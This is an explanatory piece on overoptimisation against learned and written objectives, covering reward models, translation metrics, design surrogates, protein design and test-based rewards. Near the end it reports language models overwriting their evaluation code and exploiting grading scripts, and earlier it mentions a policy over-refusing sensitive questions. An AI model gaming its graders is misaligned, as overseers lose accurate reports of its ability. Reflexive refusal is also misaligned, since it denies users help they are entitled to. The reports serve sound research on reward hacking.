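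Changing the input was enough to make one of these reward models fail. When Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu reward model only the answers to the competition problems, its choices were best at n = 4, and by n = 256 the share of correct answers had fallen by 6 percentage points. They found no clear decline when they masked the question but kept the usual conversation format, so much of the failure may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing questions.

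### Evidence from human judgements

Bai and colleagues ran the Anthropic experiment with reward models trained on separate halves of the human comparisons. They used policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and held-out reward models of the same seven sizes. The training and held-out scores eventually diverged in every case. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter one.

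Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of the policy from different points in training. Their ratings of the policy improved significantly during training, but by less than the reward models predicted.

The human labels also show that reward models are less accurate at comparing better answers. A reward model trained on all the data correctly predicted 74% of people's choices between answers from the earlier models, most of which Bai and colleagues had not trained by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell to 70% for answers selected by best-of-n and 67% for answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Some of this decline may reflect disagreement between people, since good answers are often similar, but the reward model still becomes a weaker guide as the policy improves.

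A policy can be over-optimised for one goal while still having room to improve on another. At an earlier stage of Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it. Labellers had chosen the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A policy could easily score well by refusing or by referring the user to a professional.

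### Why quality does not always fall

In tests so far, some reward models stopped improving quality as optimisation increased, while others kept improving it across the whole range tested. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as optimisation increases. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

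For best-of-n, the curve depends on how good answers are at each rank of the metric's score. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers that outscore a share u of the starting policy's answers. The winning answer's rank has the density n × u^(n−1), so its average quality is

V(n) = the integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the density moves towards u = 1, and V(n) depends increasingly on the answers with the highest scores. If higher-scoring answers are better on average at every rank, increasing n can't lower quality. If quality rises with score up to a point and then drops among the very top scores, best-of-n may improve at first and then get worse as n increases.

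Gui and colleagues found three of the four curves in real reward models. On competition mathematics, the model Skywork built on Qwen3-4B gave its best results when choosing from 256 answers (n = 256), the largest sample tested. On programming problems, Eurus-RM-7B was most useful at n = 2, and the share of correct programs had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three other reward models, including Starling-7B and Nemotron-340B, made results on the programming problems worse even at n = 2. Among the 65 combinations of reward model and task in this part of the study, Eurus-RM-7B was the only clear case of a rise followed by a fall.

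This seems to conflict with the regular declines that Gao and colleagues measured, but they applied much more optimisation. Choosing among 32 answers moves a policy about 2.5 nats from its starting point, compared with 10 nats for choosing among 60,000. Gao and colleagues also used smaller reward models than most of those Gui and colleagues tested.

In their own experiments, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a larger gold model, and used them to select from as many as 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation increased. In others, the reward model's scores matched the gold model's so poorly that it was best not to optimise at all.

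Their theorem states that, for any bounded measure of true quality, the curve changes direction at most once. This is too strong for best-of-n. Suppose that answers in the lower half of the metric's ranking are bad, those from there to the 95th percentile are good, those from the 95th percentile to the top 0.1% are bad, and the top 0.1% are good. The chance of selecting a good answer is then

V(n) = 0.95^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

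Quality rises from 45% at n = 1 to 76% at n = 4, falls to 9% at n = 80, then climbs to 63% at n = 1,000 and 99% at n = 5,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that allows for this case: V(n) can't change direction more often than Q(u) does. A single change of direction is guaranteed only if Q(u) changes direction at most once as the score rises. An engineer who sees quality fall after n = 4 can't be certain that it will keep falling, although drawing thousands more answers to check would rarely be worth the computation.

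## Learned metrics in machine translation and in design problems

Overoptimisation also occurs in fields unrelated to chatbots. Translation systems use networks trained on human ratings to choose between possible translations, and engineers use networks fitted to past measurements to look for new materials, robots and proteins. In both fields, researchers have seen an optimiser raise a network's score while making the result worse.

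### Exact search and the empty translation

A translation model gives every possible translation of a sentence a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. There are far too many translations to compare them all and choose the most probable, so most systems have used beam search, which builds a translation one token at a time and keeps only a few of the most probable beginnings at each step. Beam search often misses the most probable translation, so one might expect a more thorough search to do better.

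In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search, which always finds the translation with the highest probability under the model. Adding a token can never make a translation more probable, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found. On an English–German test set, the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, the word-overlap metric, and exact search scored 2.1.

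A small error in the model is enough to cause this. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of the 20 tokens in a good translation. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty translation scores higher if the model gives it a probability of 0.001. That error adds only about 0.001 nats per sentence to the model's cross-entropy loss, so training does little to correct it. Random sampling from the model would produce an empty translation about once in a thousand attempts, but exact search would choose it every time. Beam search produced good translations partly because it failed to find the most probable output.

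### Metrics trained on human ratings

Probability was a poor guide to translation quality, but researchers already had other metrics, such as BLEU. A later metric, chrF, compares short runs of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. Both are written objectives with obvious specification errors. For example, replacing a word in the reference with its opposite lowers BLEU exactly as much as replacing it with a synonym.

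COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics meant to correct this. COMET reads the source sentence, the translation and a reference. A multilingual language model turns each into a list of numbers, and further layers combine the lists into a score. Training reduces the squared difference between that score and a human rating. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) studied two COMET models, one trained on overall ratings of translations and the other on scores based on individual errors marked by experts.

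BLEURT compares only the translation and the reference. Its developers trained it first on millions of sentence pairs, made by automatically altering sentences, and then on human ratings. Both metrics resemble reward models, except that people rated individual translations instead of choosing between two.

Learned metrics overtook BLEU because their scores agreed better with human judgements at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and in other studies. A learned metric can detect that two sentences have the same meaning even when they share few words. But its scores come without explanations, so its errors are harder to predict than BLEU's.

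### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A metric that needs a reference can't directly choose a translation for a new sentence, because no reference exists yet. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the model's own translations as substitutes:

1. Draw a pool of translations from the model.
2. Take one of them as a candidate, and use the metric to score it against each translation in the pool as if that translation were the reference.
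3. Average these scores.
4. Repeat for every candidate and keep the one with the highest average.

In symbols, for a source sentence x and a pool S, the system chooses the candidate h with the highest value of

(1/|S|) × the sum of u(x, h, h′) over all h′ in S,

where u is the metric. "Risk" is the expected loss from choosing a wrong translation, and maximising average similarity is a way to minimise it. The method favours translations that resemble many others in the pool, so an empty translation is unlikely to win.

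The next table adapts a sentence from Amrhein and Sennrich's experiments. The correct year is 1970. The first metric is the share of words that match, position by position, and the second is the same except that it counts any year as a match for any other.

| Candidate | Average match with the other three | If the metric ignores years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green left the band in 1970 | 83% | 89% |
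| Green quit the band in 1970 | 72% | 78% |
| Green left the group in 1970 | 72% | 78% |
| Green left the band in 1980 | 72% | 89% |

With the first metric, the correct and most typical translation wins. With the second, it ties with the translation that has the wrong year, even though three of the four candidates have the right year. A small quirk of the metric could then decide between the two.

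Choosing one translation from a pool is a mild form of optimisation. For a pool of 20, the distance from the starting policy is at most about 2 nats by the best-of-n formula. Choosing this way can improve quality. Amrhein and Sennrich cite an evaluation in which people preferred translations chosen by MBR with BLEURT to those from beam search, provided the translation model was strong enough.

### Wrong numbers and universal translations

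Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to look for COMET's weaknesses. They trained models to translate between German and English, drew 100 translations of each sentence, and used different metrics to select one. For the sentence the example adapts, the translation selected using COMET gave 1980 as the year Green left the band, although the year in the source was 1970. Another misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene".

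Checking all the mismatched numbers by hand confirmed the pattern. About 4.4% of numbers were wrong in the translations chosen using BLEU and 4.6% in those chosen using chrF++, a variant of chrF. With COMET, the share was 7.2% for the model trained on overall ratings and 16.6% for the one trained on experts' error markings. Training on more detailed human judgements had not made COMET better at avoiding wrong numbers.

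An earlier test had not revealed this problem. In 2021, the organisers of WMT's metrics task used COMET to score correct translations and copies with altered numbers, and the correct ones usually scored higher. In a real pool, however, candidates differ in many ways at once. A translation with the wrong year may be more fluent than the others, and COMET's penalty for the error can be too small to offset that advantage. A metric can therefore do well on a test that changes one thing at a time and still give the highest score in a pool to a wrong translation.

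Amrhein and Sennrich also retrained COMET on artificial examples of these errors, which reduced the weakness but did not remove it. For German to English, a score for matching numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 out of 100, still below beam search's 95.9.

Stronger optimisation exposed worse errors in BLEURT. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to raise metrics' scores, instead of only choosing among finished translations. Training against BLEURT could lead a model to translate different source sentences into similar text unrelated to any of them, because BLEURT scored that text highly whatever the reference was. This resembles the collapsed training run in which a policy learned that a judge would accept "Solution" as an answer to almost anything.

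### How one metric's errors affect others

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured what happens when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a translation system and to evaluate it. They call this metric interference. Their main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation. They drew 20 candidate translations for each sentence in an English–Chinese test set and applied MBR decoding with four metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

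| Decoding method | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |

Decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48. Decoding with chrF or BLEU changed all the scores very little, and decoding with BLEU slightly lowered the BLEU score. This can happen because the candidate that agrees best with the rest of the pool is not necessarily the one closest to the human reference.

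chrF can fall even when translations have not got worse, because it also penalises good translations that use different words from the reference. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at an improvement that did not depend on COMET, the move from the 7-billion-parameter Tower model to one with 70 billion. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When the smaller model switched from greedy decoding to MBR with COMET, the two metrics still moved together on about 63% of sentences, but on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell, and these sentences caused the averages to diverge.

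The distortion also affected sentences where chrF stayed the same, with COMET rising by almost 2 points on average. Between systems that had not been optimised for COMET, a difference of that size would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

Evaluation with a different learned metric had the same problem. Decoding with COMET also improved scores from three other neural metrics, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. Neural metrics tend to have similar architectures and training data, so they can make the same mistakes. Decoding with BLEURT shifted COMET's scores relative to chrF in the same way as decoding with COMET, but less strongly. A team that optimised with one of these metrics and checked with another could easily overestimate its progress, which is a reason to include an unrelated metric.

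Human scores from WMT's 2024 competition showed a similar distortion. Automatic metrics ranked a Tower system that used MBR decoding with COMET first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. Those human scores are stronger evidence of overestimation than the fall in chrF, because people can recognise a good paraphrase.

The same problem arose with language-model judges. In Chinese-to-English translation, decoding with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the judge's own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

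Using a metric to choose training data did less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained the small language model Gemma-2B on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. The model trained on pairs selected with CometKiwi scored better than one trained on random pairs on all nine metrics, with a chrF of 26.57 compared with 24.36. Each metric still tended to give higher scores to models trained on data selected with that metric, so the scores could not show which metric was the best filter. But filtering affected translations only through what the model learned from the data, whereas MBR decoding used the metric to select every output sentence.

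Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct COMET's inflated scores. Using translations made without COMET's help, they trained a simple model to predict COMET's scores from those of other metrics, then used its predictions in place of the real scores. Agreement with human rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.678 to 0.685 for comparisons with the strongest systems and stayed at 0.828 across all systems. The gain was small, perhaps because the other metrics' scores were partly inflated too.

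### The 2025 translation competition

WMT's 2025 competition tested whether combining several metrics would prevent this kind of distortion. WMT first planned to rank systems automatically with a panel of language-model judges, to reduce metric bias. The final method combined five rescaled scores with equal weight. Two came from judges built on GPT-4.1 and Command A, which scored translations without seeing a reference, and three came from the trained metrics MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi.

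The organisers did not expect this to solve the problem. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that some participants had optimised their systems for the metrics used in the ranking. The trained metrics also correlate strongly with one another, and some teams had used the judges' prompting method as a reward. The organisers therefore used the automatic ranking mainly to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation, which decided the official order.

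The human ranking differed considerably from the automatic one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking in 15 of 16 language pairs. In the human evaluation, it was statistically tied with the best system in only two, English to Italian and English to Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was first or tied for first among the machine systems in 14.

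Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it by reinforcement learning. The rewards came from XCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of one of the ranking metrics, and from another language model prompted the same way as the judges. Kocmi and colleagues think this may explain the difference. They had no version of the system trained without those rewards, so they couldn't tell how much the training inflated its scores or whether it improved the translations.

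The automatic ranking overstated its quality, but the system still translated well in most languages. It has only 7 billion parameters, and it was the best in 10 language pairs among systems that met the competition's limits on size and openness. On English to Czech, people gave it 87.1 out of 100, compared with 88.7 for Gemini and 84.5 for the professional translators.

Egyptian Arabic was a dramatic exception:

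| System | CometKiwi | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

The probable reason is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the Egyptian Arabic that the task required. Kocmi and colleagues point out that quality-estimation metrics such as CometKiwi usually receive no information about the target language, so they would miss this mistake. The judges' instructions did name the language, and both judges scored the other three systems in the table about the same as Shy-hunyuan-MT or higher. But they still gave it about 75 out of 100, and it ranked first on the average of all five metrics. People gave an online translation service only 1.7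 on the same task, so a system could make this mistake without being optimised against the metrics.

The simpler chrF++ was not reliably better than the learned metrics. The organisers used it alone for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had established that the learned metrics worked for these languages. In Bhojpuri, chrF++ matched human ratings in placing Gemini first and scoring Shy-hunyuan-MT poorly. In Maasai, chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but human raters gave it 4.8 out of 100, behind Gemini's 9.8. Even the human translation scored only 9.6, so none of the rankings is strong evidence of useful translation into Maasai.

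The human ranking also has errors. The correlation between annotators' scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese, so small differences between systems in some languages may reflect who rated them. The collapse in Egyptian Arabic is far too large to be explained by differences between annotators.

### Optimising a design against past measurements

Engineers often use a learned metric in place of a physical measurement, because testing a new aircraft shape or protein can be slow, expensive or dangerous. They fit a network, called a surrogate, to the results of past tests and use it to predict how a new design would perform. The measurements may contain noise, but the surrogate can be wrong even where they are exact.

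Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Each past design is a list of numbers x with a measured result y. Training minimises the squared error between y and the surrogate's prediction f(x). The optimiser then keeps the surrogate fixed and changes the design in small steps:

new x = old x + η × (the gradient of f at the old x),

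where the gradient is the direction in which f rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. This is gradient ascent.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n only use the scores of outputs that the policy produces. Gradient ascent follows the surrogate's gradient toward higher scores, so it can reach a design whose score is too high without trying many designs. The danger is greatest when only a small fraction of possible designs work. A robot's body might have 60 adjustable dimensions, but most combinations of values describe a robot that can't walk. If the surrogate was trained only on robots that people chose to test, its training data contains little evidence about the rest.

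Trabucco and colleagues propose conservative objective models, which look for overestimates during training and lower them. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a design from the data and improve it with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate.
2. Lower the surrogate's prediction for the resulting design, and raise its prediction for the original one.
3. Reduce the squared error on the original measurement as usual.

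The loss function is

½ × (average squared error on the data) + α × (average f on designs found by ascent − average f on the data),

where α sets the strength of the correction.

A simplified case shows its effect. Imagine that the network could adjust the prediction for every design separately. If a design makes up a share D of the data and a share M of the designs found by ascent, the loss is smallest when

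f(x) = y − α × (M/D − 1).

With α at 0.1, the prediction is 0.4 below the measured value for a design that ascent reaches five times as often as it appears in the data, and 0.1 above it for a design that ascent never reaches. For a design that is not in the data, D is zero and nothing stops the prediction from falling. Real networks can't change each prediction separately, but training could still make the surrogate's predictions too low for every new design. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically to limit how far the average prediction for designs found by ascent can exceed the average for the data.

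They prove that, with a large enough α and some simplifying assumptions about the network, the surrogate's average prediction for the designs found by ascent is no higher than their average true value. The guarantee applies to the average, so the surrogate may still overrate an individual design. It also covers only designs reachable in the same number of ascent steps, so the final optimisation uses 50 steps as well.

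### Where the conservative surrogate helped

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven design problems. Each method produced 128 designs, and its result was the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials. The next table shows four of the problems, with scores on the benchmark's own scales.

| Problem | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Ascent on the average of several surrogates |
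| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot body ("Ant") | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 |
| Short DNA sequence | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |

For the Ant robot, ordinary optimisation did worse than the best design engineers already had. Averaging several surrogates reduced the shortfall but did not remove it. The conservative surrogate was the only method that beat the best existing design on all seven problems. Its average normalised score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent.

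Plain gradient ascent still worked well on several problems. On the DNA task, it scored 0.977, while the conservative surrogate scored 0.945. A sequence of eight DNA letters has only 65,536 possible forms, all of them valid, so an optimiser is much less likely to find an impossible design than it is with a robot. Making a surrogate conservative can reduce performance somewhat when its predictions are already good.

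These results may understate the harm in two ways. Each method's score came from the best of its 128 designs, so the other 127 could have been useless without affecting it. And for the superconductor, the protein and one other problem, the "true" score came from another model fitted to data, which might share the surrogate's mistakes. Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model have the same limitation.

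### Proteins tested in the laboratory

Laboratory tests of designed proteins avoid that limitation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and a structure predictor is a network trained to predict that shape from its amino acid sequence. Designers can use the network to find new proteins by changing a sequence until the network confidently predicts a well-defined shape.

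In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) designed proteins using trRosetta, a predictor of protein structure. They started with random sequences, for which its predictions were vague, and repeatedly changed them to make the predictions sharper. They then had bacteria produce 129 of the optimised proteins. Of these, 27 (21%) formed uniform particles whose optical properties were consistent with the predicted shapes. They determined the detailed structures of three, all of which closely matched the predictions.

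With a success rate of 21%, about four in five designs failed despite a confident prediction, so the learned score was misleading as an estimate of success. But optimising it still helped greatly in finding candidates, because a random sequence would very rarely fold into a stable protein.

Optimising against AlphaFold2, a more accurate predictor, was not necessarily safer. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used it in *Hallucinating Symmetric Protein Assemblies* to design proteins made of identical chains. Most of the sequences taken directly from the optimisation were insoluble when bacteria produced them. In *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) kept shapes designed this way but used a second network to generate new sequences for them. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 were soluble and 50 had the intended number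 of chains.

The improvement suggests that many of the shapes were achievable and that the problem lay in the optimised sequences. Part of the problem is specification error, because AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape, not whether it will dissolve. Learning error probably also contributed, because AlphaFold2 was trained mainly on proteins with known structures, so its training data included few sequences that don't fold at all.

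More recent work has made optimisation against AlphaFold2 much more productive. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) use AlphaFold2's gradients to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. A second network then rewrites the parts of the sequence that don't touch the target, and further checks remove weak candidates before anyone makes them. Between 10% and 100% of the tested designs worked, depending on the target. These rates apply only to designs that had passed the checks, so they don't show how often AlphaFold2's score alone would have been right.

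## When written objectives fail too

To keep optimisers from exploiting the errors in learned metrics, engineers could optimise only rules, such as the result of a game or a match with an answer key. This works very well for some tasks, but for others the rule's specification error is larger than all of a reward model's errors combined.

### The case for rules

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued for written objectives in an August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*. His example was AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind trained to win games until it surpassed the best human players. If DeepMind had used RLHF instead, Karpathy wrote, people would have chosen the board position they liked better from each of many pairs. After perhaps 100,000 choices, engineers would have fitted a reward model to this "vibe check" and trained AlphaGo to reach positions that the model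 scored highly.

Karpathy gave two reasons why this would fail. The first is specification error, because people's impressions of a position are a poor guide to who will win. The second, which he considered much worse, is learning error. The optimiser would quickly find positions unlike any in the training data that the reward model happened to overrate. He wrote that chatbots have the same problem, and that one might start answering many requests with "The the the the the the". Engineers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the optimiser then finds others, so they have to stop training the chatbot after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

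Nobody ran the AlphaGo experiment, but other results support both parts of the argument, including the nonsense that beat GPT-5's answers and the judge that accepted "Solution". Karpathy's claim about written objectives was narrow. He called the reward in Go "cheap to evaluate and impossible to game", and asked how anyone would write such a reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. He also thought RLHF was useful on balance, partly because people who struggle to write a good poem can still pick the best of several.

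In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model could learn from a written reward in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model, R1-Zero, which learned from two rules. One rewarded a correct final answer, which a program checked against the answer key or, for code, by running tests. The other rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

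DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for this training because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. DeepSeek added that retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process.

DeepSeek still needed reward models for the final product, R1, because it had no rule for general requests. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had judged, and one for safety on responses to 106,000 prompts. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces programming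 contests. The helpfulness model had learned only from requests that needed no complex reasoning, so this run shows that the policy lost a skill the score did not measure, but not that people found its answers less helpful.

Neither rule in R1-Zero's written reward gave any credit for readability, so the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek corrected this with another formula, the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, the new reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced performance on programming problems.

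By 2026, developers commonly combined learned and written objectives. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists preference tuning alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models against answer keys and tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR underpins most open reasoning models. The checker that grades answers may itself be a learned model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) puts a language-model checker at the core of its method, for both training and evaluation.

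### Choosing summaries by word overlap

ROUGE, a family of formulas for scoring summaries, is a written answer to Karpathy's question about summarising an article, but not a good one. It measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. If the reference is "the council approved the new bridge", the summary "the council rejected the new bridge" shares five of its six words. It would therefore score higher than "Councillors voted to build a crossing", which is accurate but shares no words with the reference.

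Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their reward models as objectives. They used a model with 1.3 billion parameters to generate up to 2,048 summaries of a post, kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or a reward model, and had people compare it with the human-written summary. With ROUGE, people's preference for the chosen summary peaked at a smaller sample size and a much lower level than with any of the reward models. Even an early reward model, trained on about three-quarters as much data, did better than ROUGE.

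ROUGE predicted labellers' preferences poorly at first, and no better than chance once the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate human ones. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, while the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

The reward models were also sensitive to small changes in wording that alter the meaning. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. On news articles, which it had not been trained on, it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs, while labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%. Its clearest fault was a bias toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher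 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) helps explain why researchers had trusted ROUGE. When averaged over many summaries, ROUGE scores correlate well with human judgements of which summarising system is better. But across 2,500 human-rated summaries of 500 news articles, ROUGE scores were a poor guide to which individual summaries people liked. An optimiser chooses or rewards individual summaries, so a metric that ranks systems well can still be a bad objective. A reward function learned from the same ratings matched human judgements significantly better, and people rated summaries from systems trained on it more highly.

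For summaries, the learned reward models were better objectives than ROUGE, but they also failed under heavy optimisation. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, until the model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. In translation, learned metrics have partly replaced BLEU for much the same reason that the reward models did better than ROUGE here.

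### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

Because a computer can run a program, we can test what the program does instead of comparing its words with another program's. Tests are therefore among the strongest written objectives, but people have to write them, and may make them too strict or too lenient.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after trying to remove tasks that faulty tests had made impossible. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI gave up on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions.

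That comes to at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, only slightly above the record at the time. It could score higher by guessing what the faulty tests required or by remembering the original solution. OpenAI also complained that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. Near the top, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

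Bad code can also pass tests. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried, an automated attacker allowed several attempts found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. Researchers wrote 80 times as many tests for an older benchmark, HumanEval, and models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. But more tests are not always better. When language models wrote additional tests for the SWE-bench tasks, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

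Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If someone has translated a problem into a statement that is trivially true, a proof can pass the check without solving the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formalized problems that reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some faults made the problems too easy, and others made them impossible.

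Optimisers have exploited written objectives for decades. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the course. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillator produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The paper also cites a 2022 study in which researchers deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

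Language models do the same when they have access to the scoring program. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the code that evaluated its answers. By the end of training, it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another experiment, eight models could overwrite their tests, but only two learned to do so without first seeing examples of cheating.

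Leading models also exploit the programs that grade them. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 such models on tasks that involved using software tools. The models exploited the grading scripts at rates between 0% and 22.3%, depending on the model. Making the graders harder to exploit cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the models' success on the tasks.

A flawed test does not always harm training. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. Training on the original tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but did not reduce accuracy on new problems. The number of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the flaws in the tests.

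### Rules and language models as answer checkers

In mathematics, engineers can directly compare rules with language models by using both to check the same answers. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the checker marks correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer that it marks wrong. Gupta and Joshi collected the following rates. The first two rows come from one study of the same problems, but the other rows cover different tasks.

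| Checker | False acceptances | False rejections | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge with medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge with science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The last column measures how much of the training signal survives. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. Training compares answers to the same question with one another, so only the difference matters:

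J = 1 − a − b.

A perfect checker has a J of 1. If J is 0, correct and wrong answers get the same average reward, so the policy learns nothing. If J is below 0, wrong answers get more reward on average, and the policy learns to give them.

If the errors are random, a positive J is often enough for a model to learn. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives an average J of 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on competition mathematics, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. The Qwen model learned nothing when half of the rewards were reversed, whereas a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

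J weights false acceptances and false rejections equally, but false acceptances do more harm. In a programming experiment with J fixed at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Without errors, it scored 20.8.

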